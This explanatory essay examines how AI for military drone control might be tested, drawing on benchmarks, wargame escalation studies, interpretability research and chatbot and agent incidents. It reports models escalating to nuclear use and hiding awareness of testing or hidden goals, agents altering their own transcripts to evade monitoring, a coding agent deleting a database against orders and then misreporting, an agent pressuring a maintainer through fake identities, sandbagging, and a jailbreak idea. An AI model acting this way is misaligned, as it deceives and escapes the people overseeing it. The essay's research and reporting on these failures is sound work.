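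When the reliability target is lower than aviation's, these assumptions are a bigger obstacle than the number of trials. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing while accepting that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. An army that wanted to rule out an error rate of one wrong task per 1,000 orders could run enough trials, but it would still have to defend its choice of test orders and the way it marked the results.

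### Tests of military law and targeting

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 519 three-option questions based on American military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Language models drafted the questions, and people checked them against the texts. One question concerns an attack that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The right answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions.

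The 20 models with published scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model with downloadable weights, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of questions, but some refusals came on lawful questions that contained words such as "engage". Johns and colleagues chose many small models because armies may want to run them on equipment in the field, and most of the larger ones were already old, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current models.

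A score of 95.4 per cent means about 24 wrong answers. Even a perfect score would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 170, and only for questions with the relevant facts already picked out. Johns and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of competence at structured judgements, not of readiness for autonomous use.

A model may pick the right rule in an exam and then break it when choosing targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested target choices directly in 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 for each of three models. Each conflict lasted 14 turns and involved six fictional countries, all run by the same model. On each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30. Half the options were strikes, including five on civilian sites such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

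GPT-4o, a joint top scorer on *ARMOR 2025*, ordered at least one strike on a civilian site in about a third of its simulations. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 did so in about two-thirds, and Google's Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. In a simulation of up to 252 actions, a player choosing at random would have hit civilian sites about 42 times, whereas LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models therefore avoided civilian sites most of the time, but the law of war prohibits any deliberate attack on a hospital.

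Short tests can miss changes in a model's behavior. Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use site, such as a railway station, a casualty figure based on past attacks. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testers who stopped after four turns would have missed the increase, and a test made of single questions could not have revealed it.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. No human officers played the same scenarios, so nobody knows how many civilian sites they would have hit. The study compares models with one another and doesn't predict how a version adapted for military use would behave.

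### Simulated crises

Drinkall adapted the set-up from a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which language models, including early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, ran eight countries in a simulated crisis. The models were quick to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). In a policy brief for Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the researchers call the behaviour "difficult-to-predict". Developers have long since replaced those models.

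In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

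At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning attack on the enemy's homeland. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but none did in 329 turns.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testers who had run only the games without a deadline might have called it restrained. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. The 12 games with deadlines produced three all-out nuclear attacks. None of the nine games without a deadline ended in all-out nuclear war, but nine games are too few to rule out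 a rate as high as about 28 per cent.

The game's rules explain part of this. The side that took the more drastic action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more drastic one, which caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. No people played the game for comparison, but Payne cites earlier work in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

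Panda and Reddie (2026), who study nuclear crises through wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games played by language models provide data about the models and very little about how human leaders would act. They suspect that the training text is partly responsible for the models' choices. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can yet trace a model's choices to such causes.

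A simulated crisis can show that a model will sometimes recommend an action its users would never accept, and one such result refutes a claim that it never does. But the simulation can't show how often a fielded system would fail, because that system would have different instructions and options, and often a person who approves the result. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The deadline result still gives an army that wants help with ordinary planning a reason to test its own system with and without time pressure.

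### The record of self-driving cars

Armies publish little about how their AI performs. Self-driving cars are the closest case with large amounts of operating data, and they also rely on neural networks that nobody can fully explain. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, draws lessons from crashes in San Francisco in 2023 in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026).

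In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people. The cars failed to detect a real obstacle in 10 per cent and planned badly in 7 per cent. According to Cummings, developers had foreseen only these last two kinds and discovered the two most common kinds after the cars were on public roads.

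One accident shows how hard it is to anticipate every case. In late 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath, where it had no sensors. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cummings concludes that armies must test AI weapons physically, on purpose-built ranges, because simulations contain only the problems their designers thought of. She prefers strict testing to a ban, and criticizes the US government for cutting its AI testing staff. Her case for real-world testing is strong, but her claim that generative AI cannot reason well enough for weapons is weaker because it relies largely on results from the time of GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed.

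Her crash figures also leave out how often the cars crash. She finds it worrying that half of self-driving cars' crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. But a safer car could have a higher share of rear-end collisions. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them rear-end collisions. A self-driving car that had the same 30 but avoided 40 of the other 70 crashes would have 60 in total, half of them rear-end collisions.

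Road data can also support the opposite case, that an opaque system can become measurably safe. Companies can count crashes per mile, repair what they find and count again, without explaining how the network works. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Injuries are a better measure than deaths at first because they are far more common, so researchers can compare them after many fewer miles. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the zero-failure formula a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

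Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because remote staff help self-driving cars when they get into difficulty. This is a fair reason not to give the network all the credit. The distinction matters less to a passenger, whose safety depends on the car and the remote staff together, but it matters a great deal to an army, because an enemy can jam the radio link needed for remote help.

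War also lacks other conditions behind the road record of driverless taxis. Taxis drive the same streets every day, while battles are much rarer. American regulators require companies to report taxi crashes, but often nobody establishes whom a strike killed. Weapons also face enemies who look for their faults, and taxis do not.

An army could build part of such a record in exercises. The orchestrator would propose drone tasks for every order, but a person would assign the drones, and engineers would compare the proposals with the person's assignments. Fifty units each giving 200 orders a day would produce 30,000 comparisons in three days, but these would all come from the same few days of weather and the same fifty commanders.

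## Looking inside the model

Exercises cannot rule out harmful behaviour on orders that nobody has tried, so the orchestrator's safety case needs other evidence that there is none. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal computations, might provide some.

### Features and circuit tracing

An engineer with access to a model's weights can record the activity of every neuron while the model processes a sentence. The record is hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must share neurons among them.

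*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way round this developed at Anthropic. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record what enters and leaves each layer of neurons. They then train a second network to turn the same inputs into the same outputs, using simpler building blocks called features. The training penalises mismatches with the original and having many features active at once, which pushes the second network to use only a small number for each token (a word or part of a word). The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's lighter commercial models, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly. If these are about Houston, the Alamo and the legislature in Austin, they label the feature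 "Texas".

Next, software traces the model's output for one prompt by calculating how strongly each active feature affects each later one. A feature with activity a and a connection of strength w to a later feature contributes a × w to it. The later feature becomes active if the sum of these contributions passes a threshold. The sums are this simple only because the researchers hold some parts of the calculation fixed, including attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. The resulting map can have millions of links, so the software keeps roughly the most influential tenth of the features, losing about a fifth of the explanation.

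This map describes the second network, which may work differently from the original model. The researchers therefore finish by testing the map on the original. They suppress or strengthen a feature and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state as Texas. The map of its calculation showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which then combined with "capital" features to promote the word "Austin". The map also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

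When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it continued with words that were not capitals. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the features that represented California, and substituted those for the "Texas" features in the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". An account that was merely plausible would probably not have predicted all three results.

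A similar trace of the orchestrator might show whether it picks Red Two because the commander named that drone or because it was the last one mentioned. The two mechanisms give the same output in most tests, but different outputs for the orders that cause accidents.

Tracing can also reveal a weakness that nobody had tested for. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. The model began to comply and refused only at the start of its second sentence. The map linked the refusal to features for the beginning of a new sentence, so the researchers guessed that a user could delay it by asking for a reply without punctuation. Adding that request made the trick somewhat more effective. A safety case needs to rule out such behaviour, and the researchers found it by reasoning from the mechanism, although the map omitted an important part of the mechanism that ran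 through attention.

### How much the method explains

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of the model's behavior for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from that quarter. They write that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

Attention causes many of the failures. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The map traced the answer to features that mark the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model selected 1945, because that selection happened in attention, which the map does not explain. An orchestrator that picks one target from a list may well select it in a similar way.

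The second network is also an imperfect copy. Its outputs for Claude 3.5 Haiku differed from the original's by 21.7 per cent on a standard measure of error. In a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues ran the copy on its own, and it produced the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of the test prompts, which left out the easiest tokens. To study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the two agree exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. When the prompt was a deliberately misspelt request for malware, corrections made up almost everything on the map for the misspelt words. This failure matters because an enemy trying to confuse the orchestrator would also choose odd inputs.

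The labels can be wrong too. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model adds two-digit numbers, where they could check every possible case, they found they had mislabelled several features after reading only the passages that activated them. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A feature labelled "civilian vehicle" might likewise respond to white paint, and nobody could check every possible vehicle to find out.

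When tracing works, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand broadly how the model produced one token. A force that gives 200 orders a day would need 200 to 400 hours of expert work daily to explain one token of each reply.

### Searching for a planted fault

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Those researchers first trained it on texts about an invented study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the study, these programs had odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe and, at the end of every poem, an extra verse about the poem itself. The researchers then rewarded the model for satisfying some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model began to satisfy other preferences that they had not rewarded, and did not disclose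 them when asked.

One feature represented the preferences from the invented study. It was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever their subject, but in only one of 100 controls that had the same words without the chat format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 per cent to about 12 per cent.

The result is impressive, but the researchers knew that the model had a fault and what it concerned. An auditor would also need to know how often the method raises suspicion about a sound model. The single active control doesn't give that false-alarm rate, because all 200 tests used the faulty model. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their method found nothing wrong, a safety case could treat that as grounds for only "a very modest update" against the model being dangerous.

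### Audits before release

By 2026 Anthropic was using a more direct tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn a record of internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in ordinary words. The other learns to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals.

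Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some tests the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although nothing it wrote mentioned one. Auditors who relied on its written output would have taken its good behaviour in those tests at face value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the findings with independent methods. This check was needed because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents assigned to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. However, the findings from the Opus 4.6 audit are case studies of successes, so they don't show how many problems the auditors missed.

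Researchers still disagree about what to look at inside a model. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes preliminary improvements to a tool that reads concepts directly from a model's middle layers. Others have gone back to studying single neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire find that neurons are easier to describe and predict than the field had assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the calculation as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. If they are right, training a second network to interpret the first may often be unnecessary.

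Simpler methods do as well or better at some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, and the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An army that knows which misreadings it fears, and has recordings of them, should therefore probably train a classifier. But nobody can collect examples of a fault they haven't thought of, and in the same work neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, seem to hide that knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tested such a model only by asking it questions could have wrongly judged it safe.

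### The reasoning a model writes out

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which give a second view of how they reached the answer. The orchestrator might write that two bridges are in view and that the northern one is nearer, then send the drone north. A commander, or a second model acting as a monitor, could see the assumption and stop the flight.

The written steps affect the answer because the model processes them as input when it produces the next words. But like a model's later account of an error, they may not describe the calculation that produced them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, in a prompt where the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine. The researchers traced its computation and found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer,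 dividing 4 by 5, and then written 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When they suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to reach that one. When they suggested an answer to an easy square root problem, the model still reached the correct result, and they found that it had actually done the calculation.

If a commander tells the orchestrator "I think it's the northern bridge", the orchestrator could likewise choose that bridge and give reasons that played no part in the choice.

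Monitoring a model's written reasoning is still useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it promising but imperfect, and warns that the opportunity may be fragile. An incident in July 2026 showed both the promise and the limits. AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's usual monitoring of written reasoning was not running. It would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, according to the company's report, quoted in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). But the agents had also tried to alter their own transcripts. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, judged that they had succeeded in altering parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry notes that METR's report does not mention the model's internal activity.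 The investigators could not question the main model involved, and worked largely from what the agents had written.

*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. The reasoning would be the main clue to many of the orchestrator's errors, since a flight to the wrong bridge, for example, looks just like a flight to the right one.

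Models also rely less on written reasoning than they used to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) described how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that by December many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If an orchestrator can choose between two bridges without writing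 out its steps, a monitor can read only the choice.

### Amodei's target for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that interpretability would mature before models became much more powerful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that a more ambitious tool, an "MRI for AI" that would find a wide range of faults in even very advanced models, would exist within five to ten years. Researchers had so far found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

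As of December 2026, the tools have found real problems in commercial models, but the published evidence does not show that they find most of them. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full explanation of how models work. Lindsey wrote that month in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had moved to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing its causes. One reason was the decline of written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

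Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems and measuring whether the solutions work. Henry quotes its claim that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working through long tasks in complicated settings.

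There are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever fully explain a large model. The most consistent finding in Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 work was that even simple replies depend on complex mechanisms, and a complete map of them might be as hard to read as the weights. A full explanation also wouldn't always be worth the effort, since a trained classifier may catch the fault that matters. These doubts count for less against Amodei's 2027 target, which was about detecting problems, because detection doesn't require a full explanation. Henry also makes the fair point that nobody read the internals of the model in the Hugging Face incident partly because the tools are young, so the incident doesn't show that reading them was impossible.

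### What an internal check would have to show

Before the orchestrator's engineers could cite any internal check in the safety case, they would need to know how often it works. They could find out by planting faults. One team would train copies of the model to misbehave, for example by swapping two drones' names whenever an order mentions a school. Another team would run the check without knowing what to look for. AISI used a similar exercise in 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose.

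The formula for clean trials also applies here. If the check finds the only planted fault, the engineers can rule out only a miss rate above 95 per cent. If it finds 60 out of 60, they can rule out a miss rate above about 5 per cent, as long as the faults differ from one another and resemble accidental ones. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. To estimate how often the text monitor it had built missed models cheating in its tests, AISI instead ran the monitor on real examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand. That sample can include only cheating that people can spot.

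An audit's detection rate determines how much a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden fault. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has one. If the audit finds a quarter of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8 per cent. If it finds 95 per cent of them, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

They would also need the false-alarm rate, measured by giving ordinary orders to copies of the model with no planted fault. If the check ran on all 200 orders a day and wrongly stopped 1 per cent, the commander would have two needless interruptions a day. At 10 per cent there would be 20, and most commanders would soon dismiss the warnings without reading them.

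Like failure rates, both figures hold only for the model version and test conditions that produced them, so the tests would have to include long exchanges and the garbled transcripts speech recognisers produce under gunfire. An army that chose a model with downloadable weights could do some of this testing itself, using the tracing software Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). If a commercial model's weights are secret, only its developer can run the check.

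## Chatbots and coding tools: release first, correct later

Companies that make chatbots and coding tools usually test a new model, release it, watch how people use it and fix what goes wrong. The drone orchestrator's engineers, by contrast, must finish their safety case before any commander uses the system.

### From first tests to withdrawal

A release begins inside the company, where staff run the model on questions with known answers, try to provoke harmful output (red teaming) and use the model in their own work. Outsiders then get access in stages, which may start with a few invited organisations, followed by a small random share of ordinary users and finally everyone. Some models never reach the last stage. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to invited organisations for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*,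 while the public got a related model, Fable 5, with extra safety classifiers.

Once outsiders have access, the company learns of problems from classifiers that scan conversations for signs of abuse or distress, users who press a thumbs-down button, and journalists who publish the worst replies they can find. It can respond within hours by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software adds to every conversation, or in about a day by restoring the previous version of the model. Further training usually takes weeks and can introduce new faults.

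Withdrawing a model for good can be hard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, a behavior developers call sycophancy. The updated model agreed with users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the update passed its checks.

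OpenAI tunes its models with several ratings at once, called reward signals, which score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Suppose a user asks about putting all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the total score, the candid reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes flattery more common. OpenAI has not published the real proportions. It believes the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy down.

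The update did well on OpenAI's tests of mathematics, programming and conversation. The company's safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. Users liked the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with other users'. That result deserved little weight, because people tend to like flattery. The test also relied on the thumbs-up button, which had helped to cause the sycophancy.

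Some expert testers did report that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so some people had the update for five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Nobody knows how many of them acted on bad advice. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the intended ones. OpenAI has since promised that behaviour of this kind can block a release, even when the company can't measure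 it exactly.

### Grok's sixteen hours

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, switched off Grok's public replies that afternoon and apologised four days later.

xAI traced the posts to a change in the software around the model. The change had brought back old instructions, which told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When an extremist wrote the post, the model matched that too. The instructions had been live for 16 hours. They were a few lines of plain English, and in hindsight the danger is easy to see. But xAI still had to find the lines responsible by trying different versions and comparing the output, because nobody can work out from the wording of an instruction exactly what a model will do with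 it.

Users spotted the fault within hours because Grok was posting in public. Six days after the posts, xAI announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Most chatbot conversations are private, and a harmful one may be discovered only when relatives read it after a death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing the model to market.

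OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). After the suit, and more than four months after the death, the company announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts when a child may be in distress, according to Claims Journal's report of the same title (2025).

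Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to Fortune (2025). A California court now handles many of the cases together. The motion that led to this, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August 2026 the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, so a trial is probably some way off. A federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported.

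As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker. The most important ruling came in a suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of his mother's claims go forward. She held that the app counts as a product where the alleged defects are in the app itself, such as missing age checks, rather than in the ideas it expresses. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. On this reasoning, a court could find an app defective for lacking age checks without anyone explaining how the model works, because an age check is ordinary software. But the parties settled, and the case ended without a trial in October 2026, three days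 after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida, which had sued in June. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The complaints also cover dangerous medical advice, the collection of children's data and agents that commit computer crimes. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

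Private plaintiffs keep filing new suits. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports a suit accusing Google's Gemini of helping a 13-year-old girl plan suicide.

It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular suicide, even with a complete record of the conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die whatever the chatbot wrote, and others may be alive because it sent them to a doctor. Researchers could learn more by comparing what happened to users of different versions of a chatbot, but they would need data that the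 companies hold.

### The case for early release

OpenAI concluded from the April update that its tests "won’t catch everything" and that real use helps show what they miss. This argument is serious because developers of self-driving cars, according to Cummings, discovered the two most common kinds of crash only on public roads. A chatbot tester who writes thousands of questions may still not think of a teenager who confides in the chatbot every night for months.

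OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed, during limited use inside the company, in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, began monitoring whole runs and then restored limited access.

This example supports small releases better than large ones, because OpenAI learned from a group it could watch closely and whose access it could cut off. Small trials can miss rare harms. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a victim. Releasing the same model to 500 million people would harm about 5,000. A company that paused at a million users could expect about ten victims, which might be enough to reveal the fault if somebody was looking for it. The need to learn from real use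 therefore supports widening access slowly rather than giving everybody an update over two days.

Correcting later is a reasonable policy if people notice the harm quickly, if it stays limited until they do, and if they can undo it. The Grok posts came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Users noticed them within hours and xAI could delete them, although many people had already read them. OpenAI noticed within days that an update had made its model flatter users, but by then the update had reached a very large number of people. In the lawsuits over suicides, the alleged harm went on in private and nobody can reverse it. The same model could meet the conditions when it helps with homework but not when someone uses it as a confidant, so a company has to judge each use separately. An army that let a model choose targets would fail at least the third condition, because it could not undo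 a wrong strike.

### A coding agent's loop

Programmers can often undo a coding agent's mistakes. The agent runs in a loop like the drone controller's, but works with files and commands instead of aircraft. Suppose a programmer asks it to stop a map from showing drones that have already landed. The model outputs a request to search the project for the map's code, and the surrounding software returns the files. The model then outputs an edit, giving the old lines and the new ones, and the software makes the change. The model outputs a command to run the project's tests. If a test fails, the software sends the error message back to the model, which outputs another edit. This continues until the tests pass or the model outputs a closing summary.

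A failed test hurts nobody, so the agent can make many mistakes on the way to a working program. The danger is that its commands can affect more than that program, particularly if the model follows hostile instructions hidden in a file it reads. Some programmers approve each command, while others let the agent run freely in a sandbox, an area of the computer sealed off from everything else.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit, a coding company. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it himself.

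The freeze was only text in the conversation, and no code enforced it. Replit had not foreseen the need to keep its agent away from a customer's live data. Its chief executive apologised within days, and the company began automatically separating live and test databases. It also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Engineers could design both fixes without knowing why the model had issued the command.

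A more serious incident took place in late July 2026, during a routine cybersecurity test at AISI. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It also created false online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, iTnews reported. AISI searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, and it is adding live monitoring and finer network controls to future tests. Offering a model by invitation limits who can use it, but this agent reached someone who had never agreed to take part in a test. After investigating several incidents of its own, Anthropic judged the misbehaviour more serious than anything of that type in its earlier published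 assessments.

An agent can also do less than its users think. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had produced weaker work on some safety research tasks without disclosing this.

### Checking the code instead of the model

The developer in AISI's test did not need to know how Mythos 5 works to reject its code. People can examine a program before they run it, even if they don't understand the model that wrote it. Coding agents also produce conventional software, so an inspector could trace each line to a requirement, as DO-178C mandates for aircraft software.

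Checking a result can be much easier than producing it. A sorting program may be long, but a few lines of code can confirm that its output has the same items as the input, in the right order. Each test checks only one input, so most inputs go untried. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

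A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets a requirement for every possible input. An engineer first writes the requirement as a mathematical statement in a formal language. A person or a language model then writes the program and a proof that it satisfies the statement. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step does not follow. A bad proof from an unreliable model therefore wastes time but does no other damage. Engineers still have to trust the checker, the statement and some assumptions about the hardware.

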